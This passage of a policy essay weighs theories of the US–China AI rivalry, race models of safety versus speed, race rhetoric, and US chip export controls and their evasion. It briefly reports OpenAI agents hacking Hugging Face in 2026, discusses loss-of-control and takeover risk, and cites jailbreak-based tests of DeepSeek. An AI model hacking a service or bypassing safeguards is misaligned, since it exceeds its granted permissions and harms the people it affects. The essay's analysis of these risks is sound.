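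He first objects that the deadline keeps moving. In January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything in 2026 or 2027, and the company's new paper looks ahead to 2028. This objection is weak by itself, because a forecast that slips by a year can still be roughly right, and models have improved very quickly since then.

Ding's second objection is stronger. Anthropic wrote that a government could put a new AI capability into military use "in weeks, not years". Ding replies that electricity took decades to transform armed forces, and did so mostly through communications, transport and logistics rather than through dramatic new weapons. If AI follows a similar pattern, its military effects may appear in supply and repair as well as in drone swarms.

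Ding also cites OpenAI, where three engineers built a software product without writing any code by hand. They still had to change how they worked. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up poor AI output, and their main job became designing the environment for AI agents, specifying the agents' goals and checking the results. Ding argues that if experts at the company that made the AI had to make these changes, a whole economy or army will need far longer to adapt.

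He also rejects the choice between an American and a Chinese AI system, because companies mix the two. For example, the American search company Perplexity has offered its subscribers Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

One reader of the newsletter replied that Ding gives almost no attention to recursive self-improvement. This is the main gap in Ding's argument, although he concedes that self-improvement might make AI different from earlier technologies. Electric motors could not rearrange a factory, but an AI system can write the software that connects it to a company's records, train the staff and draft new procedures. A sufficiently capable system might fit into an existing job much as a new employee does, leaving the employer less to reorganise. The OpenAI example can also support this objection, because three people produced a working product in a way that had been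 impossible a few years earlier.

How much self-improving AI could shorten adoption depends on how much of the delay it can remove. Suppose adoption would normally take *T* years, AI can speed up a share *p* of that work, and it does so by a factor *s*. If the steps follow one another, the new time is:

*T* × (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*)

If adoption normally takes ten years, AI that makes 60% of the work five times as fast would cut it to 5.2 years. Even infinitely fast AI would cut it only to four, because the other 40% (new machinery, legal approval, winning workers' trust) would take as long as before. If AI could speed up 90% of the work, adoption would take 2.8 years at five times the speed and one year with infinitely fast AI.

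All these times are longer than the American lead of three to nine months. China would therefore match today's best American models well before most American organisations had finished adapting to them. The best-model theory would hold across the economy only if AI removed nearly all the delays, including those that have little to do with intelligence.

### Where each theory fits

Some uses of AI need hardly any diffusion. An AI laboratory can apply a new model to its own research on the day it finishes training, and an intelligence agency with a few specialists and enough chips can use one to look for software flaws. JPMorganChase thinks that models such as Claude Mythos could widen the gap in cyber abilities between countries overnight. Ding doubts that attackers will gain more than defenders. He notes that when Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, worked with Mythos, many of Mozilla's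 systems turned out to be relatively well protected. Whoever is right, a lead of a few months could matter in cyber conflict.

Diffusion theory fits most of the rest of the economy and much of military power better. Supply, maintenance, training and weapons production involve millions of people and old equipment. OpenAI's and Google's figures also support the theory, since their models complete far shorter tasks in the companies' everyday work than benchmark trends would predict. A country could therefore hold a real advantage in hacking and AI research for a few years without becoming much richer or stronger in other ways.

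The two theories also imply different things about who holds power at home. If the best model decides the rivalry, power goes to the few people who control that model, whether they run a company or a government. Governments have historically needed the cooperation of many skilled workers and independent firms to spread a technology, which limited the concentration of power. That limit would weaken if AI supplied the skills. Widespread use of AI can also strengthen a state directly. The State Council's AI+ plan calls for AI in public security, early warning and the policing of cyberspace, as well as in agriculture and elder care.

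### What each theory predicts by 2030

| | If the best model decides | If diffusion decides |
|---|---|---|
| Time from a model's release to routine use in large organisations | Weeks or months | Years |
| Effect on national productivity by 2030 | Already large in the leading country | Modest, with most gains in the 2030s or later |
| Cost of being six months behind in models | High and rising | Low for a country that adopts well |
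| Skilled countries without frontier models | Fall behind quickly | Keep pace by using other countries' models |

American success in 2030 would not show which theory is right, because both predict an American advantage. Ding also expects the United States to do better at diffusion, and the theories differ mainly on how soon the advantage appears and why. Very large productivity gains before 2030 would count against Ding's view, since he thinks AI's main effects on national power may be ten years away or more. Small gains would count against Anthropic's timetable, but 2030 would be too early to confirm that diffusion ultimately decides the outcome.

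Cases where a country or industry has only one of the two advantages would be more useful. If Chinese manufacturers using models six months old raised output per worker faster than American manufacturers using the newest ones, that would be considerable evidence for diffusion theory. South Korea offers a similar test because it has many engineers but depends largely on other countries for frontier models. The best-model theory would gain support if industries with early access to a new model pulled ahead and stayed ahead after their competitors got it too.

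China's 90% target will help little here, since China could meet it largely by selling new phones. A better measure would be how much work AI completes without human correction, by industry and country, and output per worker before and after a firm adopts AI. The US Census Bureau already surveys companies about their use of AI, and the Action Plan calls for studies of AI's effect on productivity. China would need to publish comparable figures, including for firms that run open-weight models on their own computers.

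## How racing changes what each side does

A government that thinks the country with the best AI model will win the rivalry has a reason to hurry. Developers can often go faster by testing less, so hurrying may make their AI more dangerous. How much safety each side gives up depends on what it expects to lose by finishing second and on how close its rival is.

### What counts as a race

In a strict race, each side's best speed depends on the other's, and finishing first is worth much more than finishing second. Suppose a developer can raise its chance of winning by 20 percentage points by cutting its safety tests. If first place is worth 100, that gain is worth only 2 when second place is worth 90, but 20 when second place is worth nothing. The developer will accept far more risk in the second case.

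Other kinds of rivalry can look similar:

- In ordinary competition, the runner-up does well too. Carmakers watch each other's launch dates, but several of them can make a profit.
- In an arms race, two states build up weapons in response to each other. There need be no finish line, because what matters is the balance of forces at any given time.
- In a security dilemma, steps one state takes for its own safety make its rival less safe and provoke a response. This can happen without any prize. Rhodium Group's *The real stakes of the AI race* describes a "snowball effect" of this kind, in which tougher American technology controls lead a cornered China to look for leverage over the United States.

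The rivalry between the United States and China has elements of all of these, and much of the commercial evidence suggests ordinary competition. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reports that the top model among users of the coding tool Cursor changed nearly every month in 2025. Dan Wang, in a 2025 letter quoted by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, denies that there is "a clear end point or a shiny medal for first place". Even Anthropic, which wants a large American lead, thinks the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line. The strict definition would fit best if the first country to build superintelligence gained a decisive advantage, so anyone who doubts that premise has reason to doubt that the rivalry is a race in that sense.

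People can also race when it doesn't serve them. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, accepts that AI developers are going fast and call it racing, but she doubts that going fast is clearly in their own interest. Game theory can be used to work out when it would be.

### A model of safety and speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

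Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's "enmity". At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. Enmity therefore depends on fear of disaster as well as on hostility. A country that dreads defeat but thinks a disaster would be ten times as bad has an enmity of only 0.1.

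Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can let it win, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the second team. Or it can undercut the leader by lowering its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. It then wins, and its expected value is just under *s* − Δ. Undercutting doesn't pay as long as:

*s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*

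Armstrong and colleagues find that the leader chooses as much safety as it can while still winning, so its safety level is the smaller of 1 and Δ/*e*.

| Lead (Δ) | Safety at enmity 0.5 | Chance of disaster | Safety at enmity 1 | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 80% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 40% | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 0.5 | 50% |

With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.1, the second team gets 0.1 by letting the leader win and slightly less by undercutting it on safety. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the second team would undercut it, because doing so would get it almost 0.4, compared with 0.25 for letting the leader win.

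The risk also depends on what the teams know and on how many there are. Armstrong and colleagues assume that capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. A high *μ* means that skill matters more than risk-taking. Their formulas give these overall chances of disaster when *μ* is 1 and enmity is 0.5:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
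| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

In the model, the race is always safest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and so does a team that knows a rival is close behind. This is awkward for governments, which have strong reasons to find out how close the other side is.

More teams usually mean more danger, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. If *μ* is 5, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%. Only weak teams gamble in that case, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams.

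The model leaves out a lot. The teams choose their safety levels once, with no chance to learn, bargain or slow down. Only the winner can cause a disaster, whereas a real runner-up might also build a dangerous AI. Enmity can't exceed 1, so no team prefers a disaster to a rival's victory. In the model, safety always slows a team down, although some real safety research makes AI more reliable and so more useful.

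### Whether a lead buys safety

Anthropic made a similar argument in its May 2026 policy paper, saying that neck-and-neck competition would push companies to release models without prudent testing and make governments reluctant to regulate them. It said a lead of 12 to 24 months would give democracies "breathing room".

The formula supports this, but the size of the benefit depends on how long full safety would delay a project. If the delay is 12 months, a three-month lead counts as 0.25, which allows a safety level of 0.5 at an enmity of 0.5, and a 12-month lead allows full safety at any enmity. If the delay is four years, even a 12-month lead counts as only 0.25.

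Jeffrey Ding, who criticised Anthropic's paper in ChinAI, is not convinced that a large American lead makes AI safer. He cites Armstrong and colleagues, but the passage he quotes is about the exception for extra teams, not the size of the lead. Their result on the size of the lead supports Anthropic's view.

One better reason for Ding's doubt is that an American laboratory's closest rival may also be American. Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between the superpowers. If rivals differ in enmity, the leader's safety level is the smallest value of Δ/*e* among them. Suppose again that full safety takes 12 months. A Chinese laboratory is three months behind the leader with an enmity of 0.8, and an American one is a month behind with an enmity of 0.2. The Chinese laboratory limits the leader's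 safety to 0.31. If the lead over China grew to 12 months, safety would rise only to 0.42, because the American rival would then set the limit.

The follower's reaction is another problem. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose between pausing, which is completely safe, and racing, which carries a 15% risk of disaster if the racer wins. In one case, the states are well-informed enemies for whom losing is worth nothing. If a disaster is twice as bad as a safe win is good, the paper's formulas imply that two equally capable enemies can settle on either a mutual pause or a mutual race.

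If one state has a lead that makes it 88% likely to win when both pause, it will pause whatever the other does. The follower will race, because that triples its chance of winning to 38%. The chance of disaster is then about 6% (38% of 15%), compared with 15% if both race and zero if both pause. Roussel and colleagues call this "Subversion". If a disaster were only as bad as a safe win is good, both states would race with or without the lead, so the lead would not make disaster less likely.

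A leader might also prefer to keep its lead rather than use it for safety. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team gains nothing by winning earlier or by a wider margin, so it uses its whole lead for safety. Real companies and governments do gain from a wider margin, through higher sales, better weapons and more bargaining power. In Anthropic's favourable scenario for 2028, the American lead is still growing, whereas it would shrink if the United States were using it for safety.

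There is some evidence of leaders both choosing caution and protecting their lead. Anthropic gave up sales for the sake of caution when it limited early access to Claude Mythos Preview. It reports that the makers of Firefox used the model to fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. But the company delayed only the general release, and by June it had newer models. President Trump put the lead first when he called off the signing of a security order in May.

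A laboratory or government with a lead can therefore be more cautious without falling behind, but it may not choose to. Anthropic's claim would be stronger if laboratories or governments had committed to slow down by a stated amount once they were far enough ahead.

### The dangers of racing

Rendall and colleagues identify three kinds of danger: the United States could lose the race, the race could lead to war, or both countries could lose control of the AI they build. Besides the usual worries about war, they warn that a race could encourage governments to automate decisions about nuclear weapons, leaving less time to correct a mistake.

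Unlike earlier arms races, the AI race brings a danger that people will lose control of the systems they build. Racing leaves less time for alignment research, which tries to make AI pursue the goals its designers intend, and draws money and people away from it. Racing also encourages secrecy, which makes public debate and cooperation between the two countries harder. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40% of AI researchers saw at least a 50% chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. This is only expert opinion about something nobody has observed at full scale, but it shows that the worry is common in the field.

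The least cautious developer may also decide the outcome for everyone. Suppose five developers independently judge whether a dangerous system is safe, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that it is. The chance that at least one of them releases it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Pressure to finish first would raise each developer's chance of making that mistake.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating. Their argument starts from two assumptions made by people who favour racing: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival.

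A rival that understood the stakes would see the project as a threat to its existence and might attack before the project was finished. The rival might not attack if it didn't understand the stakes, but then it wouldn't be racing. The leader could try to keep the project secret, but the necessary data centres would be hard to hide. The rival might also hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be too close to leave time for safety. The lead may not last if China can steal the leader's work, but China has more reason to attack if it can't.

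The same assumptions imply that AI would be harder to control. An AI that could defeat every army and every other AI would probably have to improve extremely fast, and methods for controlling it might not keep up. Whoever did control such a system could also overpower their own country's institutions, so a race meant to protect democracy from a foreign dictator might lead to dictatorship at home.

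The argument is strong against anyone who is sure that superintelligence will be decisive, but weaker against a government that considers this merely possible. Such a government could want a lead as insurance, in case China takes superintelligence seriously later. Rendall and colleagues themselves think policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make a preventive attack less likely. But uncertainty about whether superintelligence will be decisive also weakens the case for accepting a large risk of disaster to finish first.

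### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

A critic could accept all these dangers and still think racing unavoidable. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race even though both would prefer restraint. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence creates a trust dilemma instead, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. They illustrate it with these payoffs, where the first number in each pair is America's:

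| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **United States races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

(Read in the usual way, their printed table swaps the 2 and the 0. That would make restraint best whatever the rival did, which contradicts their own explanation.)

If *p* is the chance that China holds back, the United States should hold back when 10*p* is greater than 2*p* + (1 − *p*). This is true when *p* is above 1/9, so the United States would need to be only about 11% confident that China will hold back. This threshold depends heavily on the value of winning alone. If winning alone were worth 9 instead of 2, the threshold would be 50%. If it were worth 12, racing would always be better, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma.

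The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether winning alone would be better than mutual restraint. Katzke and Futerman think the dangers make winning alone much worse. Someone who thinks AI will be easy to control, or who expects to be among the people controlling it, could reasonably disagree. A government's interests may also differ from those of its citizens, who would bear much of the risk and have little say over the result.

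### The case for racing anyway

The best argument for racing compares its dangers with those of letting a rival go first. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% risk of losing control of it. If it holds back, it expects a 20% chance that China will build it instead, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as loss of control. A government that cares only about national survival will go ahead, because that is the smaller risk.

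That choice could be much worse for humanity as a whole. If a Chinese superintelligence also had a 10% chance of escaping control, American restraint would leave a 2% risk of global catastrophe (10% of 20%) instead of 10%. Restraint would also become the better choice for the United States if an agreement cut the chance of a Chinese project to 5%, or if haste raised America's own risk above 20%. If American superintelligence could neither prevent a later Chinese project nor protect against it, the United States would face both dangers, for a total risk of 28%.

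Supporters of racing add that it matters who wins. Anthropic fears automated repression if an authoritarian government leads, and considers Chinese laboratories less careful. As of 2025, only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results. In tests by the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

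These figures support the case for an American lead, though they come from a company with a commercial stake in one. They mainly concern people misusing a model, so they are weak evidence about who would be better at controlling a superintelligence. American laboratories have control problems too. Rendall and colleagues cite investigations into how OpenAI's agents hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face in 2026.

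Leopold Aschenbrenner hoped that the United States could "cash in" part of a "healthy lead" to do extra alignment work during an explosion of AI progress. Rendall and colleagues reply that this plan requires China not to attack first. It also requires the American government to make alignment a priority, and they see little sign of that under Trump. The plan also relies on an American monopoly not producing a dictator at home.

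Katzke and Futerman think the United States can pursue a general technological advantage without racing to build superintelligence. It could keep its lead in chips and spread useful AI through its economy. But the same chips and laboratories serve both goals, so China might not be able to tell which one Washington was pursuing.

### Whether talk of a race helps create one

If each side's choice depends on what it expects the other to do, talk can change behaviour. Suppose a government would hold back if it thought its rival was at least 50% likely to do the same. An adviser who persuaded it to lower its estimate from 60% to 40% would cause it to race. The rival might then notice, lose confidence in the government's restraint and start racing too, and the adviser would appear to have been right. *An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2018) considers the dangers of race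 rhetoric as well as those of an actual race.

Talk of a race with China is common in the United States, and companies and politicians often use it to argue against restrictions on technology. When the Senate questioned Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg about a privacy scandal in 2018, he warned that restricting American innovation would let Chinese companies get ahead, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. OpenAI's later submission on the White House's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every proposal, including one to relax copyright restrictions on training data. In May 2025, Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to "saddle AI developers with European style regulations", according to Lawfare.

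Companies use the same story to support opposite policies, as Anthropic and Nvidia do on chip exports. This suggests that many people repeat the story because it helps them get what they already want, though that doesn't make it false. Transformer is also connected to the debate. It discloses that its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also funded two research centres that appear to have influenced the Biden administration's policy.

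Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of the University of Cambridge, goes furthest in rejecting the story. In The Wire China in 2025, he and Kristy Loke argued that China was not racing towards AGI and that the real race was among American companies, which used the threat of Chinese AGI as a justification. In a later chapter that Rendall and colleagues quote, he concludes that the idea of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

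China's behaviour since 2025 partly supports him. Its five-year plan of March 2026 says only that the country will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", and Transformer finds no concerted effort by Beijing to pool the country's compute. Chinese laboratories still publish the weights of many strong models, an odd choice in a winner-take-all race. However, Amadori and colleagues cite a Reuters report that China told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons. A security dilemma would produce such caution even without a race to superintelligence.

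American conduct is mixed too. The Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title, but Washington has let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government convinced that a few months' lead would decide the future would probably not allow those sales. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), an earlier paper by two of Rendall's co-authors, concluded that no race to AGI was yet under way, though some of those involved believed one had started. The companies come closest to racing in the strict sense, since each has reason to release a model sooner when a competitor is about to release one.

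The effect of arms-race language is easiest to see in American policy. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that it has led the United States to sacrifice regulation at home. In 2024, a website funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz urged Californians to oppose a bill requiring safety tests, warning that it would "let China take the lead on AI". But the same fear also led to more government intervention under President Biden, whose administration imposed export controls on chips.

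There is less evidence that American talk has changed China's course. The Action Plan came out while Chinese and foreign experts were meeting at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, told Transformer that one Chinese participant pointed to the plan's opening line about a race for "global dominance" and said it made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

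## Export controls: the rules and the ways around them

Fear of falling behind China has made many American politicians wary of regulating AI at home, but it has also led them to restrict what American companies sell abroad. Since October 2022, BIS has tried to keep China from getting the best AI chips and the means of making them. It has rewritten its rules several times as companies found new ways, some legal and some not, to supply China with compute.

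### How a control works

BIS keeps a list of goods, software and technology whose export may need a licence. Each entry has a technical description and a code, such as 3A090 for advanced AI chips and 4A090 for the computers that contain them. Whether a sale needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the buyer and the intended use. BIS also announces how it will judge applications. Under a "presumption of denial" it refuses almost all of them, while under "case-by-case review" officials can approve a sale if they find the risk acceptable.

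The description of an AI chip depends mainly on its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length in bits of the numbers used

Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. It works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, but multiplying speed by bit length gives the same TPP, so a seller can't get under the limit by quoting a different format.

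BIS also keeps an Entity List of companies and institutions that it considers a risk to American security or foreign policy. A listed buyer may need a licence even for goods that others in the same country can buy without one.

The foreign direct product rule extends these controls to goods made outside the United States. A chip from a Taiwanese factory can need an American licence if American software helped design it or American machines helped make it, even if the chip never enters the United States. Nearly every advanced factory uses American tools, so the rule covers nearly every advanced chip. Foreign manufacturers mostly comply because they could otherwise lose access to those tools.

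### From the first rule to the H200

In late August 2022 the government notified Nvidia and its American rival AMD of limits on their exports, and BIS published a general rule on 7 October. Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022) explains that BIS added new entries to its list, restricted supplies for supercomputers and chip factories, and widened the foreign direct product rule. A chip needed a licence if its TPP was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Connection speed mattered because a large training run spreads the work over thousands of chips that constantly pass results to one another.

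Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which calculated as fast as its restricted chips but had slower connections to other chips. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the connection test. A chip now needed a licence if its total processing performance (TPP) was at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a high "performance density", meaning TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The density test kept suppliers from replacing one large chip with several small ones. The rule also extended the licence requirement to Chinese-owned companies outside China and to dozens more countries.

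Nvidia's published specifications give these results:

| Nvidia chip | TPP | Connection speed (gigabytes a second) | Restricted in 2022 | Restricted after 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,400 | 900 | No | No |

Nvidia's H20 computes at about a seventh of the H100's speed, but it has fast connections and plenty of memory, so it is quite good at running trained models.

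In January 2025, shortly before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere, with easier terms for close allies. It would also have controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models. Exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of the rule (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*). In May, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it.

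Policy on sales to China itself also changed direction. In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 there, and in July said it would grant one. In December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, which matches the H100's TPP and has more memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect by replacing the presumption of denial for certain chips with case-by-case review.

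The conditions, published in the Federal Register, capped shipments of each product to China and Macau at 50% of the amount sold for use in the United States. Exporters also had to show that the sales would not take foundry capacity away from American orders, and recipients had to screen anyone who used the chips remotely. Shipments had halted by late November 2026, according to *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*.

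### The rule of November 2026

Export law mainly covers the movement of goods, and a chip does not move when someone rents remote access to it. Chinese companies could therefore use Nvidia chips in Malaysia that they could not import. The Bureau of Industry and Security dealt with this in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) by regulating the supply of chips to data centres and any later change in who uses them.

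An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a "significant volume" of compute to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or in any country under an American arms embargo, including China. If a data centre starts serving such customers later, its owner or operator needs the licence. Data centres that were already serving them have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS will review applications case by case, so the rule allows some renting to continue.

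Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12 million, or about 760 H100s (12,000,000 ÷ 15,800). Operators can't avoid it by dividing one large computer among several buildings, because BIS adds up the capacity of linked data centres. Supplying the equivalent of a million H100s without a licence would take more than 1,300 separate sites, each just below the limit.

BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose videos or products for an app's users. This could become a weak point, since the same chips can recommend videos and train language models. A company such as ByteDance does both, and an outside operator may find it hard to tell which job a customer is running.

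The rule also covers countries that chips might pass through on their way to China. Exporters now need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees an unacceptable risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. BIS threatened any government that tolerates evasion with measures such as import restrictions and new licence requirements.

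The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has tightened its January 2025 rule for foreign foundries, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The January rule followed news in 2024 that TSMC had made processor dies that ended up in Huawei's Ascend chips, even though Huawei was on the Entity List. A foundry must now presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless the foundry can show otherwise. The November rule leaves fewer ways to overcome that presumption for designers from countries that need a licence for AI chips, wherever the chips are made.

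Finally, BIS formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule. China's Ministry of Commerce objected the day after the new rule came out. Tao reports that the ministry said the limits on remote access interfered with normal trade between Chinese and foreign companies.

### Chipmaking machines and memory

Controls on finished chips would achieve little if China could make equally good ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security has therefore restricted chipmaking equipment since October 2022. It expanded those limits a year later and announced further revisions in *Commerce Releases Clarifications of Export Control Rules to Restrict the PRC's Access* (2024).

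A larger change came in December 2024. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) reports eight new and eight revised list entries, covering high-bandwidth memory, chipmaking machines and related software. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes two new foreign direct product rules issued at the same time, and says the aims are to delay China's advanced AI and hold back its domestic chip industry.

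The memory control has a large exception for memory already packaged with a processor. Each H200 carries 141 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, so licensed sales of the chip also supplied China with a part that its own chipmakers can't buy separately.

Chipmaking machines are easier to control than chips, since a lithography machine is the size of a bus and needs its maker to maintain it. But the United States depends on the Dutch and Japanese governments to restrict what their companies sell and repair. The Dutch government has not let ASML ship its extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines to China. SMIC relies on older deep-ultraviolet machines and their maintenance, and Anthropic wants governments to close the remaining loopholes for both.

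### Smuggling

Smugglers usually buy servers through a company in a country that is allowed to have them, then send them on to China with false paperwork. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security, Grunewald and Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because they had to work from court cases, press reports and traders' advertisements.

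Prosecutors have since brought much larger cases. In March 2026, the Department of Justice announced charges against three people for allegedly conspiring to divert servers assembled in the United States (*Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In October, it announced the arrest of the owner of a technology company near Los Angeles for alleged smuggling (*California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026). In December, prosecutors expanded their New York case (Department of Justice, *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026), adding the owner of a company that makes parts for Chinese missiles and radar (Viviani, *Chinese missile parts supplier, Megaspeed linked in $2.5B Nvidia server smuggling case*, 2026). The courts have yet to test these allegations.

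If a chip and its share of the server cost $40,000, $2.5 billion would buy about 62,500 chips. That is a lot for one case, but only about a sixteenth of the million H100s' worth of compute that Chinese companies were expected to rent abroad in 2026. Unlike a renter, the owner of smuggled chips can use them in secret, and no foreign provider can switch them off. This makes smuggled chips attractive to buyers who could never get a licence. In November 2026, *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026) reported that universities under American restrictions had obtained Nvidia chips.

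The best-known investigation concerns Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore that began as an offshoot of a Chinese gaming business. In an unusual step, the Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department issued a joint statement about the case on 17 November. *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) reports that the inquiry began in 2024 and that Commerce asked Nvidia for its records of sales to the company in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed that June. Around the same time, BIS agents inspected how Megaspeed was using the chips and interviewed one of its executives, Alice Huang.

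BIS did not put Megaspeed on the Entity List for another 17 months, until 23 November 2026. Rhodium Group cites reports that Commerce paused its investigation after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted BIS.

Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) reports that the seven companies are in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand and that BIS will presume denial of any licence. BIS based the listing on a "significant risk" of diversion but did not find that diversion had occurred. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

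Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, noticed that BIS had left out of the listing a footnote it often uses to extend restrictions to foreign-made goods. Since TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, he questioned whether the listing would block their sale. BIS replied that its general rules on advanced chips already cover those chips wherever they are made.

Smuggling is hard to stop because the goods are small for their value. At eight chips per server, 62,500 chips would fill about 7,800 servers, which inspectors would have to find among ordinary shipments of computers. Blacklisting a company may also do little if its owners can register another. The Chip Security Act would require ways to check where a chip is. It was one of three export-control bills that Congress was considering adding to its annual defence bill.

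A chip could prove its rough location by replying quickly to a nearby computer. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a message from Singapore to a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds to get there and back. A chip in Singapore could reply in one or two. The check would not identify the person using the chip, and smugglers could disconnect it from the internet, but a chip that stopped replying would give inspectors a reason to visit.

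### Stockpiling

Chinese buyers can also stock up before a restriction takes effect. Governments often give them time because businesses need notice and officials need to consult allies. Squire Patton Boggs notes that for some items in the December 2024 rules, companies did not have to comply until the end of the month. Before the October 2023 revision, Chinese companies had about a year to buy A800s and H800s legally, and DeepSeek used H800s to train V3, the model on which it built R1.

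A stock of chips loses importance quickly. If the capacity added worldwide keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, a purchase equal to 10% of this year's additions would equal only 4% of next year's and 1.6% of those the year after. A stock of chipmaking machines is worth more, because a maintained machine can make new chips for many years.

Nobody can recall chips after a legal sale, so governments can only give less warning before new controls take effect. Shorter notice would surprise American and allied companies as well as Chinese ones. Governments can still ban spare parts and repairs for chipmaking machines after they are sold, which would gradually reduce the value of equipment already in China.

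### Renting compute abroad

Renting has probably been the largest of these channels for compute. Rhodium Group estimates that ending remote access, smuggling and H200 licences would raise the American advantage in compute in 2027 from 6:1 to 12:1. If American capacity is the same in both cases, those three sources would provide half the compute available to Chinese companies. In 2026, the rented compute alone exceeded the total from all the Ascend 910C chips Huawei had sold by March.

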